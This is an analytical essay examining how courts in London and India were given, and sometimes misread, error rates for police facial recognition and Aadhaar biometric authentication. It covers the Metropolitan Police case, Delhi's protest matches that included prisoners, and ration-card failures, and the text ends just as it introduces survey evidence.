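Lindsey Chiswick, the force's lead on facial recognition, told the court in a witness statement that the laboratory had found no statistically significant differences by gender or race in how often the software recognised people on the watchlist or wrongly flagged others. This fairly summarises Mansfield's conclusions at thresholds of 0.60 and above.

Seven recruits set off all 12 false alerts behind the 1 in 6,000 figure. Four were Asian and three were Black, although White recruits made 45% of the passes. Mansfield concluded that the imbalance wasn't statistically significant, meaning chance could plausibly explain it.

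As a rough check, if every pass carried the same risk, the probability that none of the seven would be White is 0.55 to the power of seven, or 1.5%. Mansfield's cut-off for significance was 5%, so "not significant" looks like a generous description, although a comparison picked out after seeing the results deserves a stricter standard and seven people can't prove that software is biased. All seven were also aged 21 to 30, an age group that made 26% of the passes. On the same simple model, that would happen by chance about once in 12,000 tests.

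The difference between ethnic groups is much clearer at lower thresholds, where there are more errors to count. At 0.56, 22 of the 111 Black recruits set off a false alert, compared with 8 of 98 Asian recruits and 3 of 170 White recruits. Black recruits were about 11 times as likely as White recruits to be wrongly matched, and Mansfield reported this difference as significant. He recommended a threshold of 0.60 or above partly for this reason.

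Raising the threshold to 0.64 removed every false alert in the test, and Mansfield counts a system with no false alerts as fair by definition. But the test was too small to show who would be affected by the few errors that remain in real use. Running 4,000 passes against 178,000 photographs gives roughly as many chances for a false alert as running 46,000 passes against the force's usual list. On the streets the force records about one false alert per 250,000 faces, so a test of this size would most likely produce none, whether or not the software was biased.

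Mansfield's criteria do answer this, because he also treats a system as fair if the difference between groups is too small to matter in practice. A handful of false alerts a year in a city the size of London might meet that standard. But that is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, and a judge told only that the difference was "not statistically significant" wouldn't know that anyone had made it.

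The test's results on missed matches raise a similar problem. At a threshold of 0.60, the software recognised Black women on 83% of passes and the other recruits on 90%. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance if the software treated both groups alike, was 0.051, just above the 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance.

### What the force counts as a false alert

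The "False Alert Rate" in the Metropolitan Police's deployment log is the number of false alerts divided by the estimated number of faces scanned. On 9 January 2026 in Croydon, the system scanned 7,720 faces and gave nine alerts, one of them false. The log gives the rate as 0.01%, although 11% of the alerts were false.

The force's count of false alerts is strict in that it includes alerts officers rejected on sight, without stopping anyone. But the log splits true alerts into "confirmed" and "unconfirmed" without defining the terms. Presumably an unconfirmed alert is one where officers agreed with the software but never established who the person was.

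From January to 7 September 2026, the log has 13 false alerts out of roughly 2,400, or about 0.5%. It also has around 40 alerts listed as true but unconfirmed. If all of those were mistakes, about 2% of alerts would be false, still far below the 72% that South Wales Police recorded in its trial.

The court also had operational figures in the pleadings and evidence. At the judges' request, one of the force's barristers summarised them in a note:

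| Period | False alerts |
| --- | --- |
| 1 January to 10 September 2024 | 2.1% of alerts; one per 33,435 faces |
| 11 September to 31 December 2024 | none in 453 alerts |
| 1 January to 10 October 2025 | 12 |

The note splits 2024 at the date of the new policy, which makes the policy appear to have improved accuracy. The more likely cause is the threshold, which the force raised from 0.60 to 0.62 and then to 0.64 in July, so the first period mixes three settings. Zero errors in 453 is also unremarkable, since a 0.5% error rate would produce only about two.

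Even in that first period, the system did at least five times better than the laboratory's 1 in 6,000, despite longer watchlists, so the higher threshold in the last weeks explains only part of the difference. More than half of the test passes were by Asian and Black recruits. The laboratory's figure also rested on seven people, so one or two unusual faces could have changed it considerably.

### Three small percentages

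Three figures from this case look alike and count different things.

| Figure | What is counted | Divided by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.06% | people identified at a deployment | everyone on the watchlist |
| 0.0004% | 12 false alerts | more than three million faces scanned in a year |
| 0.5% | 10 false alerts | 2,077 alerts, September 2024 to September 2025 |

The 0.06% comes from a statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, which intervened in the case. It is an average over 130 deployments, equivalent to finding about nine people from a list of 15,537. It isn't an error rate, because most people on the list were nowhere near the cameras that day. It bears on whether such long lists are useful, but the judges recorded it without drawing any conclusion from it.

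The 0.0004% figure comes from Sir Mark Rowley, the Commissioner, in the Metropolitan Police statement on winning the case. His 12 false alerts "last year" match the barrister's count, which stops on 10 October. Either the system produced no more false alerts in 2025, or he divided a part-year count by the number of faces scanned in the full year.

The 0.5% figure is based on the force's annual report and the alert total that POST gives for the same year. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that officers didn't stop four of the 10 people wrongly flagged and spoke to the other six for under five minutes. South West Londoner calculates that false alerts fell from 87.5% of all alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. But 87.5% is exactly seven out of eight, so the 2020 figure may come from only a handful of alerts, and the improvement may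 be smaller than it looks.

Eight of the 10 people wrongly flagged were Black. The force told the BBC that this was a very small sample and that the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether that's right depends on how many of the faces scanned belonged to Black people:

| Black people's share of faces scanned | Chance of eight or more out of 10 if the risk is equal |
| --- | --- |
| 13.5% (their share of London's population in 2021) | 1 in 260,000 |
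| 30% | 1 in 630 |
| 40% | 1 in 80 |
| 50% | 1 in 18 |

At the usual 5% level, the imbalance is statistically significant unless Black people made up roughly 45% or more of the three million faces. The force parks its vans in some areas with large Black communities, but 45% overall seems unlikely. The force may have used a different comparison, such as the ethnic mix of everyone who set off an alert.

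A significant imbalance could come from the watchlist rather than the software. If Black people are over-represented on the watchlist, a Black passer-by has more potential look-alikes on it, so software that is equally accurate for every ethnic group would still wrongly flag Black passers-by more often. The same innocent people would be flagged either way. Telling the two causes apart would require the ethnic make-up of the crowds and the watchlists, which the Court of Appeal lacked in Bridges.

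### The national database

Seven weeks before the hearing, on 5 December 2025, the Home Office published the laboratory's test of a different tool, the Cognitec software that police use to search the Police National Database. At a threshold of 0.80, the National Physical Laboratory (2025) found that searches for people who weren't in the database wrongly returned someone at very different rates:

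| Group | Searches that returned a wrong person |
| --- | --- |
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |

Nearly all of the errors in the Black group involved women. These differences are far too large to be due to chance.

In Mansfield's test of the same recruits, NEC's software had put the right person first in every one of about 4,000 still-image searches, and no two strangers or non-identical relatives had scored above 0.653. A finding that one product is fair at one threshold doesn't carry over to another product, even when the same laboratory tests both with the same faces. The force's live cameras run NEC's software, so the claimants couldn't easily have used the Cognitec results in court.

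The Home Office said that police training and procedures protected the public from the bias, but also asked the police inspectorate to examine the matter, with support from the Forensic Science Regulator. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, complained that nobody had told it about the problem and asked for "urgent clarity", the technology news site DIGIT reported. The association of elected police and crime commissioners said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, which it attributed more to "luck than design".

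The lack of known cases is weak reassurance, because a person whom detectives interview after a wrong match may never learn that a face search produced their name.

The Home Office plans to use a different algorithm, made by Idemia, in a new national matching service. The laboratory has tested that algorithm too, at the Home Office's request, and Home Office officials say the findings will inform the settings and operator training.

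### Legislation and appeal

No Act of Parliament deals specifically with live facial recognition, as Big Brother Watch pointed out when the force published its annual report. Police rely on their common-law powers, data protection law and their own policies. The government opened a consultation on police use of facial recognition and biometrics the day it published the Cognitec results, according to the commissioners' association, APCC (2025). After the judgment, Rowley urged ministers and Parliament to enable the technology and not "over-regulate" it.

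The High Court's ruling doesn't bind the Court of Appeal, which in Bridges overturned the High Court on the clarity of the rules. The ruling also leaves room for a claim based on discrimination. Holgate and Farbey accepted that a policy with discriminatory effects would be unlawful, but rejected the point here because the claimants had barely argued it. A future claimant could start from the force's own figure of eight out of 10.

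## Delhi Police face matching before two Indian courts

Delhi Police have twice had to tell judges how well their face-matching software works. The first time was in the Delhi High Court, which had ordered a trial of the technology in the hope of finding missing children. The court heard that one trial had produced 2,930 matches, but also that accuracy was below 1%. The second time was in India's Supreme Court in August 2026, when the police reported that facial recognition had identified 2,873 people with police records at a student protest. On 1 September the judges allowed a criminal case against those people. Within three days, journalists had reported that at least 25 of them were in prison at the time of the protest.

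### Missing children

*Sadhan Haldar v NCT of Delhi* began with a petition about a missing child. (NCT stands for National Capital Territory.) A missing child may be living in a care home whose staff don't know the parents' names, while the police hold the parents' photograph of the child. Comparing care home photographs with police photographs by hand is slow, and facial recognition seemed to be a faster way to do it. In 2017 the High Court ordered a trial run. The police acquired their software in March 2018, according to Free Press Journal's *Delhi Police uses facial recognition software to identify ‘habitual protesters’*.

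| When | What the court heard | Divided by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2018 | The software had matched 2,930 children | 45,000 children living in care homes |
| Later in 2018 | Accuracy was 2% | Unclear |
| January 2019 | The software had not solved a single case | Missing-child cases |
| August 2019 | Accuracy was below 1%, and the software had matched boys with girls | Unclear |

The first figure was a count of matches. For 6.5% of the children in the homes, the software found someone similar in the missing-child records, but this did not show how many of the matches were correct. Newspapers nonetheless reported that the police had traced nearly 3,000 missing children in four days.

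Even decent software could have got many of these matches wrong. In the British laboratory test, Cognitec's software returned a match in 2.7% of searches for people who weren't in the database. At that rate, 45,000 searches would produce about 1,200 matches even if none of the children had been reported missing. Children are also harder to match than adults. NIST's tests have found more false positives among them, and a child photographed at four may look quite different at nine.

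The 2% is harder to interpret, because it could be a share of at least three different totals.

| If the 2% is a share of | Then in the April 2018 trial |
| --- | --- |
| the software's matches | about 59 of the 2,930 matches were right |
| the children scanned | the software correctly identified 900 children, so 31% of its matches were right |
| the missing children searched for | all 2,930 matches could have been right, if the police had searched for about 146,500 missing children |

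In the third case, the software might be working well. It can't find a child who isn't living in any of the homes, so a low success rate might only mean that most missing children were somewhere else.

The January 2019 figure makes it hard to believe that most of the 2,930 matches were right. If they had been, the police would have had thousands of families to contact and would surely have solved some cases nine months later. The first reading, that 2% is the precision, fits best, though even 59 correct matches should have led to some solved cases. Perhaps the 2% came from a separate test, or perhaps nobody followed up the matches. My best guess is that nearly all the matches of April 2018 were false and that the later figures describe the same failure in different ways. The software or the photographs may also have changed in the meantime. A count of how many matches the police had confirmed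 and how many they had ruled out would have settled the question, but the figures don't include one.

Someone has to find out who the child is to identify most false matches, but anyone can see that matching a boy with a missing girl is wrong. Counting these obvious errors gives a minimum number of false matches and a way to estimate the total. If the records held equal numbers of boys and girls and the software did not take sex into account, about half of its false matches would be between a boy and a girl, so the total would be about twice the number of obvious errors. The same reasoning applies to the prisoners whom the software later placed at a protest.

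### What the police meant by 80%

The police kept using facial recognition after it failed to find children. In December 2019, during nationwide protests against a new citizenship law, they used it to screen the crowd at a rally held by Prime Minister Narendra Modi. The Free Press Journal reported that they were looking for "law and order suspects". Marda (2020) notes that newspapers also reported that the police used it to identify "habitual protestors" and "rowdy elements". When campaigners asked for the legal basis, the police cited the High Court's order in Sadhan Haldar, which concerned missing children.

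In 2022, replying to requests under India's Right to Information Act, the police said they treated a similarity of 80% or more between two faces as a positive result. They treated anything lower as a "false positive" that needed corroborating evidence.

Under the usual definitions, a result below the threshold is neither a true positive nor a false positive. The police's wording suggests that officers may still see weaker matches and investigate them if other evidence supports them. If so, the 80% threshold only separates stronger leads from weaker ones, and a person can come under suspicion at some lower, unknown score.

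The 80% figure gives very little information about errors, because the same score means different things in different products. Nobody can say how often Delhi's software is wrong at 80% without testing it on a database as large as the one the police search. The police's face database has around 350,000 known criminals, according to The Patriot's *Facial recognition CCTV network to expand across Delhi under Safe City Project*. An officer quoted in the article treats the score as a likelihood, the same mistake the British judges made.

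According to The Hindu's *Delhi Police’s use of facial recognition technology*, the police match images against photographs of people they have had in custody, taken under the Identification of Prisoners Act 1920. Parliament replaced that Act in 2022 with one that lets the police collect more kinds of data from more people.

By the time of the 2022 replies, the police had already used the software in serious cases. Mahiti Adhikar (2022), a blog that reprints the Indian Express's report on the replies, lists the February 2020 riots in northeast Delhi, the Red Fort clashes during the 2021 farmers' protest, and the 2022 Jahangirpuri riots. The 2020 riots killed 53 people, most of them Muslims. In March 2020, Home Minister Amit Shah told Parliament that facial recognition had identified more than 1,100 of those involved. Like the figure of 2,930 children, this was a number of matches given without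 the number of mistakes.

A wrong match can do serious harm in a system where people can wait years for trial. *As AI Took Over Policing in Delhi, Who Bore the Brunt?*, a joint investigation by the Pulitzer Center and the Indian news site The Wire, found people whom the police had arrested solely because of facial recognition, with no solid corroborating evidence. One of them, whom the reporters call Ali, spent more than four and a half years in jail before a court gave him bail.

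The strongest criticism of these prosecutions is that the police have published no error rate for criminal suspects. Critics often quote the 2% figure, as StartupTalky's *Guilty Until Proven Innocent* does, but it doesn't show that 98% of the matches in the riot cases were wrong. It described a search for missing children, with different photographs and a different database, and it isn't clear what it measured even there. Some officers also seem to have little faith in the software. After a 2021 rally at which people reportedly shouted anti-Muslim slogans, officers told The Hindu that the software could marginally narrow down suspects at best.

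### 2,873 people at Jantar Mantar

In June 2026 students began a sit-in at Jantar Mantar, a permitted protest site in central Delhi, over alleged irregularities in NEET, the national entrance exam for medical schools. Their leaders included a satirical political group called the Cockroach Janta Party. On 20 July the police stopped the protesters from marching on Parliament, and violence broke out.

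The police then put four facial recognition units at the main entrances and exits, according to The Week (2026). A. A. Rahim, a member of the upper house of Parliament, later asked the Supreme Court to stop such surveillance. His petition, *Writ Petition Under Article 32 of the Constitution of India* (Rahim, 2026), also mentions a surveillance vehicle, drones and officers wearing smart glasses with face recognition.

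The police told the Supreme Court in an affidavit that the system had identified 2,873 people between 20 and 26 July. They denied watching the whole crowd, and Bar and Bench's *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests* reports their claim that they had used the technology only to find people with criminal records. That claim describes only the results they kept, because the system has to scan everyone's face to find out who has a record.

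The total of 2,873 stayed the same for weeks, but the description of the people it counted changed.

| When | Who described them | Description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 July | Police officials, to the press | 2,873 people identified, 989 of them with criminal antecedents |
| August | Police, in the affidavit | 2,873 people with matches in police records |
| 1 September | Government lawyer, in court | 2,873 people with serious criminal antecedents |

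The first row comes from Hindustan Times' *101 murder accused among 989 identified in CJP protest* (2026). The rows look contradictory, but the affidavit probably explains the difference. Civilsdaily's *Police camera 'caught' murder, rape accused at Jantar Mantar protest*, a summary for civil service exam candidates, reports that 1,884 of the 2,873 fell into a residual category of other offences under the general criminal codes and special laws. That leaves exactly 989, who seem to be the people with a record for one of the named serious crimes, such as murder, rape or robbery. The other two-thirds had some other record. Some of those other offences may also be serious, but "serious criminal antecedents" is an overstatement for the list as a whole.

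Brut's *How Delhi Police Identified 2,873 People Using Facial Recognition At CJP Protest* reports that the police found 2,402 of the people in Crime Kundli, their own biometric database, and 471 in dossiers. They linked 92 people to more than ten cases each and classed 47 as "history-sheeters", habitual offenders on whom they keep a file. According to Civilsdaily, the affidavit doesn't specify whether the people on the list were convicts, accused, or merely named in a case.

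Neither account of the affidavit includes the number of faces scanned, the number of matches officers rejected or any test of the software. The petition puts the protest at a little over 10,000 people at its peak, so the 2,873 people police claimed to have matched to their records over a week equal more than a quarter of the largest crowd. Delhi has more than 20 million people. If about 350,000 of them have a photograph in the police database, that is under 2% of residents, and at that rate the cameras would have had to capture roughly 160,000 different people to include 2,873 who were in the database. Students are probably less likely to be in it than the average resident. The government's explanation was that "anti-social elements" had infiltrated the protest, which would raise the rate, but false matches would also increase the number of matches.

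It's also unclear where the cameras recorded these people. An official told Madhyamam, an Indian newspaper, that most were captured by cameras in parts of northeast and southeast Delhi, several kilometres from the protest. If so, the scanned crowd was much larger than the protest, which would make 2,873 less surprising, but "identified at Jantar Mantar" would be wrong for most of the list. The affidavit's breakdown lists only 174 people under the North East district, though the districts may refer to where the police hold the records. NDTV's *Face Scan Done, Cops Now Zero In On Delhi Protesters* reports that officers found the 2,873 by reviewing recorded footage from 20 to 22 July, whereas the affidavit runs to 26 July. The list may therefore combine live and retrospective matches, which usually have different error rates.

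### The order of 1 September 2026

The government had promised the protesters' leaders that it would drop the criminal cases arising from the protests. It asked the Supreme Court to do so because the police can't simply withdraw a first information report, the document that opens a criminal investigation in India, once they have registered it.

Chief Justice Surya Kant and Justices Joymalya Bagchi and V. Mohana agreed. Using Article 142 of the Constitution, which lets the court make any order it considers necessary for complete justice, they quashed the cases and barred new ones anywhere in India over the protests of 20 to 25 July, with one exception. Supreme Court Observer's *SC quashes Jantar Mantar protest FIRs across India* reports that the police asked to open a single new case against the 2,873. Solicitor General Tushar Mehta, appearing for the government, said the investigation would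 cover only bodily harm and property damage, not taking part in the protest.

The judges were careful not to endorse the list. "We don't say they are offenders. Allegedly," said the Chief Justice, who added that the court didn't have enough material to conclude that the protest as a whole had been infiltrated. Vrinda Grover, a lawyer at the hearing, pointed out that the 2,873 were only "prima facie present" at the site and that there was no prima facie case that they had committed an offence. Another lawyer, N. Hariharan, asked to see who was on the list, and the Chief Justice directed the government to file it. The judges declared that the order would not be a binding precedent.

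In objecting, Grover accepts the police claim that these people were at the protests, the only claim that depended on the software. Their presence is also treated as fact in some of the reporting. In *Supreme Court Quashes FIRs Across Country Over Student Protests; Bars Future FIRs*, for example, court reporter Debby Jain (2026) calls them individuals "who were present" at the protests.

The judges treated the list as a starting point for an investigation, and a fairly high error rate might be tolerable for that purpose. But the order also gave a match an immediate legal effect, so an error in the software can decide whether someone is safe from prosecution, whatever the police do next. A protester who broke a window on 20 July but didn't match anyone in the database is now safe, while someone with an old conviction who spent the week at home could still be prosecuted if their face resembled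 a protester's.

The list may not have depended on the software alone. At an earlier hearing on 3 August, a lawyer complained that the government had identified all the protesters by facial recognition. Mehta replied that the police had also used social media and other things, according to Live Law's *Student Protest Violence* (2026). Neither account of the affidavit mentions other sources for the 2,873.

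### The prisoners

The Indian Express then checked 205 of the people on the list against police, jail and court records. According to Civilsdaily, at least 25 of them were in Delhi's Tihar, Mandoli or Rohini prison complexes when the software flagged them.

| Alleged offence | People checked | In prison when flagged | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Murder | 101 | 17 | 17% |
| Rape and sexual offences against children | 67 | 4 | 6% |
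| Attempted murder | 37 | 4 | 11% |
| All | 205 | 25 | 12% |

Several reports used the wrong total for the error rate. Outlook India's *Jantar Mantar Protest* (2026) described "at least 25 of 2,873 people", or 0.9%, which makes the problem seem minor. But only 205 of those people had been checked, so the rate supported by the check is 25 out of 205, or 12%. The summary of OECD's *Delhi Police Facial Recognition System Misidentifies Jailed Individuals at Protest* (2026), an entry in its AI incident database, gives the figure of 25 without a total.

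A person can't be in Tihar and at Jantar Mantar at once, so these matches are errors if the records are right. The 12% is then the minimum share of false matches among the people checked, because it counts every match to a free person as correct.

That is very unlikely. The software has no information about who is in prison, so it can wrongly match a passer-by to someone in jail or to someone who is free, and prison records reveal only the first kind of mistake. Let F be the number of false matches among the 205, and c the share of the relevant people in the database who are in custody. If false matches fall on both groups in proportion to their numbers, about F × c of them should involve prisoners. The newspaper found 25, so F is about 25 ÷ c, and the share of matches that are false is about 12% ÷ c.

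| Share of the relevant database in custody | False matches among the 205 | Share false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 25 | 12% |
| 50% | 50 | 24% |
| 30% | 83 | 41% |
| 20% | 125 | 61% |
| 12% | 205 | 100% |

The answer depends heavily on c, which the police could look up but nobody has published. Delhi's prisons have held around 20,000 people in recent years, about 6% of a database of 350,000. That is below the lowest value in the table, but the 205 were mostly people accused of murder or rape, who are much more likely to be in custody than the average person with a police record. For them, a share between 20% and 50% is plausible but only a guess, and it would make between 24% and 61% of the 205 matches false. If the database goes back decades, the share in custody will be lower and the software's performance worse.

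The assumption that false matches fall evenly could be wrong in a way that makes the software look better or worse than it is. Prison staff photograph inmates on admission, so prisoners may have newer and clearer pictures in the database than people last arrested years ago, and clear frontal pictures may produce more matches of every kind. If a prisoner's record were twice as likely as a free person's to be falsely matched, the 41% in the table would fall to about 26%. On the other hand, the newspaper looked only at Delhi's prisons, so it would have counted anyone jailed in a neighbouring state as free, along with anyone who was in hospital or at work in another city.

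The count of 25 cases out of 205 is also subject to chance, so the underlying share could reasonably be anywhere from 8% to 17%. That would put the 41% figure anywhere from 28% to 58%.

The 205 were also not a random sample, because the newspaper checked the people facing the gravest allegations, including all 101 accused of murder. The 12% therefore doesn't apply to the rest of the list. People with minor records are less likely to be in prison, so a similar check of them would find fewer impossible matches even if the software were wrong just as often. The estimated share of false matches may apply more widely, since there is no obvious reason the software would confuse murder suspects more often than thieves. If it holds for the whole list, a range of 24% to 61% would mean about 700 to 1,750 false matches among the 2,873. This extrapolates from 7% of the list and could be badly off.

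The match dates are harder to explain. Three of the 25 matches date from 24 July, 21 from 25 July and one from 26 July. But The Week reported by 25 July that the police had identified more than 2,500 people, and the petition cites a newspaper article from the day before with the same figure. The police would therefore have added fewer than 400 people in the last two days, or about 13% of the list. If the 205 followed the same pattern, only about 27 of them would have dates of 25 or 26 July, and 22 of those 27 would have been in prison.

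Even very bad software is unlikely to produce that. The dates on the list may instead record when officers ran the footage, or when a camera last recorded the person. In the first case, someone the police filmed on 20 July and jailed on 23 July could be listed as a prisoner "at the protest" on 25 July, and the match would be correct. The dates on which the 25 entered prison would show whether this happened. It seems unlikely to explain most of the 25 cases, since murder suspects in India often spend months or years in custody, and the police did not give this explanation in their reply, as Civilsdaily reports it.

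For comparison, 72% of South Wales Police's alerts in Edgell's review were wrong, and in London the figure is now about 0.5%. In both places, operators compared the pictures before anyone acted, and both forces counted the alerts they rejected. The Delhi figures are for names the police had put before the Supreme Court.

### Field verification

The police respond that they take no action on a match until officers have done "field verification" to establish whether the person was at the site. This verification was still pending at the time of the newspaper's check.

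This is a reasonable safeguard in principle, because a list with 60% precision can provide useful leads if somebody checks each one properly. Those checks will presumably rule out the 25 prisoners, who were in custody at the time. But the police could have removed them before filing the affidavit by comparing the list with the prison register, which takes no fieldwork. They didn't, which suggests that nobody had checked the list much when the judges relied on it.

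Verification will also be hardest for the people who need it most. A man who was home alone on 25 July can't document it, and his criminal record may make officers less inclined to believe him. Civilsdaily says the police have published no standard or deadline for the checks. No one tells people that the software has flagged them, so they can't come forward with an alibi.

If the police recorded how many of the 2,873 their checks confirmed, ruled out or left unsettled, the court could still get an estimate of the system's precision at a real event, a figure that has been missing since 2018. The estimate would be imperfect, since officers would be assessing their own software, but better than anything the High Court received about the missing children.

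### The challenges still open

Rahim's petition mainly argues that no law authorises the police to scan a peaceful assembly. It relies on the test from the Supreme Court's 2017 privacy ruling, which the court later applied to the national identity scheme Aadhaar. Under that test, an intrusion on privacy must have a basis in law, a legitimate aim and a proportionate effect. Accuracy bears mainly on proportionality, so the judges could decide the case on the basis in law without asking how often the software is wrong, much as the High Court in London did in Thompson and Carlo. Rahim does demand strict proof of the police's claim to have identified numerous people with criminal records. He filed the petition in late July, before the prisoner check.

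The Pioneer's *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest* (2026) reports that the judges agreed on 13 August to hear the petition with the other protest cases. Rahim also says that the police have admitted they did no privacy impact assessment for facial recognition. The News Minute's *Delhi Police's AI surveillance network and why it's under scrutiny* reports that a separate petition over surveillance at Jantar Mantar went to the Delhi High Court.

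An older challenge comes from Hyderabad, in the southern state of Telangana. In May 2021, during a Covid lockdown, police there stopped S. Q. Masood, a social activist, told him to take off his mask and photographed him without explaining why. He asked the Telangana High Court to declare the state's use of facial recognition unlawful, and in January 2022 the court called on the state to respond. The case has so far yielded no public error rate. The city's police offer crime figures instead. Their commissioner, C. V. Anand, told Fortune (2022) that jewellery muggings had fallen from 1,033 a year to fewer than 50 after the city installed cameras and other technology. Even if the cameras caused that fall, the figures don't measure how many people they wrongly flag.

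On 3 November 2026 the Supreme Court asked for a response to a further plea, which challenged facial surveillance at designated protest sites. Jain (2026) reports in *What Is Reasonable Expectation Of Privacy In Public Place?* that Justice Bagchi asked what privacy a person can reasonably expect in a public place.

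## India's Aadhaar judgment and the cancelled ration cards

Aadhaar, India's national identity scheme, gives each resident a number tied to their fingerprints and iris scans. A 2016 Act lets the government require this number from people who claim subsidies. Where ration shops use fingerprint readers, one member of a family has to press a finger on the reader every month to collect subsidised grain. If the reader doesn't recognise the finger, the family may go home without grain.

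In *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) v. Union of India* (2018), four of five Supreme Court judges upheld most of the Aadhaar scheme as constitutional. The judges had seen failure rates ranging from 0.232% to 49%.

Aadhaar matches biometrics, while Samagra Vedika, the software behind the cancelled ration cards in the state of Telangana, matches government records. Aadhaar's task is easier than that of Delhi's police cameras, because claimants give their number and the system compares their fingerprint with one stored record. The most important error here is a false negative, in which the system rejects the right person.

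### From 0.232% to 49%

| Figure | Who produced it | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99.76% accurate, 0.232% failures | UIDAI, the agency that runs Aadhaar | Not stated |
| 6.00% failures for fingerprints, 8.54% for irises | UIDAI, answering the petitioners' questions | People (Aadhaar numbers) |
| Over 98% of residents can authenticate | UIDAI, from early trials | People |
| Failures of 49% in Jharkhand, 37% in Rajasthan, 6% in Gujarat, 5% in Krishna district | The government's Economic Survey 2016–17, from estimates that states reported | Not stated |

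The petitioners accepted UIDAI's 99.76% success rate but argued that, with more than 1.1 billion people enrolled, a 0.232% failure rate would affect 2.76 million people. The arithmetic is a little loose, since that total requires about 1.19 billion people, and a 0.232% failure rate implies a 99.768% success rate, which rounds to 99.77%.

Nobody explained what the 99.76% figure measured. It probably describes enrolment, when the system compares each newcomer with everyone already registered to catch duplicates. UIDAI gave the court a similar figure, 99.86%, in its account of that process. A system can be very accurate at enrolment and still fail to recognise a labourer's worn thumb on a reader in a village shop.

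UIDAI had a figure closer to that problem. Of the 616 million people who had tried to authenticate by fingerprint, 37 million had failed, which is 13 times the total the petitioners had called phenomenal. The table with this figure is on page 176 of the official law report, but the majority used only the 0.232% figure when it discussed exclusion about 220 pages later.

The 6% is ambiguous too. It could count everyone who ever failed, including people who succeeded on a second try, or only those who never succeeded. Biometric Update's *Aadhaar authentication rate falls to 88 percent* reports that a slide in the UIDAI chief's presentation to the court showed that the success rate for government services had fallen from 96.4% in 2013 to 88%, a failure rate of 12%.

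### Attempts, transactions and people

An attempt is one press of a finger. A transaction is one visit to the ration shop, which may include several attempts. A person or household makes many transactions. The failure rates per attempt, per transaction, and per person or household can differ greatly.

Suppose each fingerprint press independently fails one time in five and the shopkeeper allows three tries. All three fail in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of visits. A household that collects grain every month then has a 1 − 0.992¹² = 9.2% chance of going without at least once in a year.

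| Unit | Failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| Attempt | 20% |
| Transaction (one monthly visit) | 0.8% |
| Household, over a year | 9.2% |

The fingerprint reader's operator could truthfully claim a 99.2% success rate while one family in 11 loses at least a month's food every year. The procedure matters as much as the hardware. In a 2012 study for UIDAI that the Supreme Court of India also cites, accuracy was 96.5% with a person's best finger and 99.3% with two fingers, so using two fingers cut failures by a factor of five.

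The example assumes that failures are random, but a finger that fails in March will often fail again in April. If 1,000 households each collect rations once a month, a 0.8% failure rate per transaction means 96 lost rations a year. If the failures are random, about 92 households would lose rations, most of them for one month. But the same rate could also mean that eight households lose their rations in all 12 months, which is much worse.

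Authentication failures probably cluster among certain people. UIDAI told the Supreme Court of India that fingerprint failures were slightly more common among people over 70, and researchers in Jharkhand found them especially common among the elderly and manual labourers. Any person named on a ration card can authenticate for the household, so a widow who lives alone has fewer fingerprints to try than a family of five.

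The majority used the 0.232% in two incompatible ways in one paragraph. It first treated the figure as a share of authentications, pointing out that some of the failures might have been unrelated to welfare. It then treated the remainder as a share of people, saying that 99.76% of beneficiaries would suffer if the court scrapped Aadhaar. If 0.232% were the failure rate per monthly visit, about 2.7% of households would fail authentication at least once a year.

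### The majority: repair the scheme

Justice A. K. Sikri, writing for the majority, pointed out that the Act doesn't deprive people of a benefit when their fingerprint fails, and that the government had promised to accept other proof of identity. Researchers and NGOs had described people losing their rations, but the government disputed their studies, and the majority was reluctant to strike down an Act of Parliament on untested evidence. It also thought that scrapping Aadhaar would do more harm than the failures did. It chose to "plug the loopholes rather than axe a project", and said that no one entitled to a benefit should lose it because of a failed match.

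The 99.76% figure is a machine's success rate, but Sikri used it as the share of beneficiaries whom Aadhaar helps, so it doesn't support the claim that 99.76% of beneficiaries would suffer without Aadhaar. Many families already got their grain before the fingerprint checks began. In a survey of 80 Hyderabad households, which the dissent cites, 89% said they had been receiving their full rations at the correct price. Scrapping Aadhaar would mainly hurt people who couldn't prove their identity without it, or whose grain used to go to holders of fake cards.

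The government had better evidence for its case. A 2005 Planning Commission report estimated that 16.67% of subsidised grain was lost through "ghost" cards, which belong to households that don't exist. The majority could have weighed that estimate against the number of genuine families turned away.

Sikri was right that a failed fingerprint scan doesn't always mean a missed ration. If shopkeepers scan an iris instead, send a code to the person's phone or write the sale in a register, everyone might still get their grain even with a 20% failure rate. The court therefore needed to know what share of failures left people without grain. UIDAI couldn't provide that figure because it left these exceptions to the ministries and states that ran the schemes. It also couldn't give failure rates by state because it didn't track where authentications took place.

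The majority accepted the fallback without testing it. Its scepticism was also uneven, because nobody in court had tested the 99.76% figure either. The petitioners are partly to blame for that, because they used UIDAI's failure rate to reach an alarming total and so conceded that the rate was tiny. The French think tank Ifri argues in *Questions of Fact* (2018) that the case raises questions about shortcomings in how the court conducts judicial review.

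### The dissent: no acceptable failure rate

Justice D. Y. Chandrachud, the only dissenter at the Supreme Court of India, found the Act unconstitutional, partly because the government had passed it as a money bill, a procedure that sidelines the upper house of Parliament. He wrote that no failure rate was acceptable in welfare, since a family denied food may starve. He thought the government should have dealt with these failures when designing the system. A parliamentary committee had warned in 2011 that biometrics might fail for as many as 15% of people, because so many Indians do manual work.

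The most striking figures Chandrachud cited, 49% for Jharkhand and 37% for Rajasthan, are also the weakest. The Economic Survey gave them as estimates without stating what they were a share of. Chandrachud later described the 49% as a failure rate "for beneficiaries", which suggests that half of Jharkhand's claimants were denied benefits. If the figures were failure rates per attempt and people could try three times, about 12% of visits would fail in Jharkhand and 5% in Rajasthan.

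Differences in fingerprint quality are unlikely to explain why the failure rate in Jharkhand was eight times that in Gujarat. The economist Jean Drèze, whom Chandrachud cites, listed five things that have to work at once: the link between the Aadhaar number and the ration card, the shop's machine, the internet connection, the remote servers and the fingerprint match. If each independently works 98% of the time, all five work about 90% of the time. The state figures probably reflect poor connections and different ways of counting as much as biometric errors.

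The small surveys in the dissent are better evidence because they counted people who went without:

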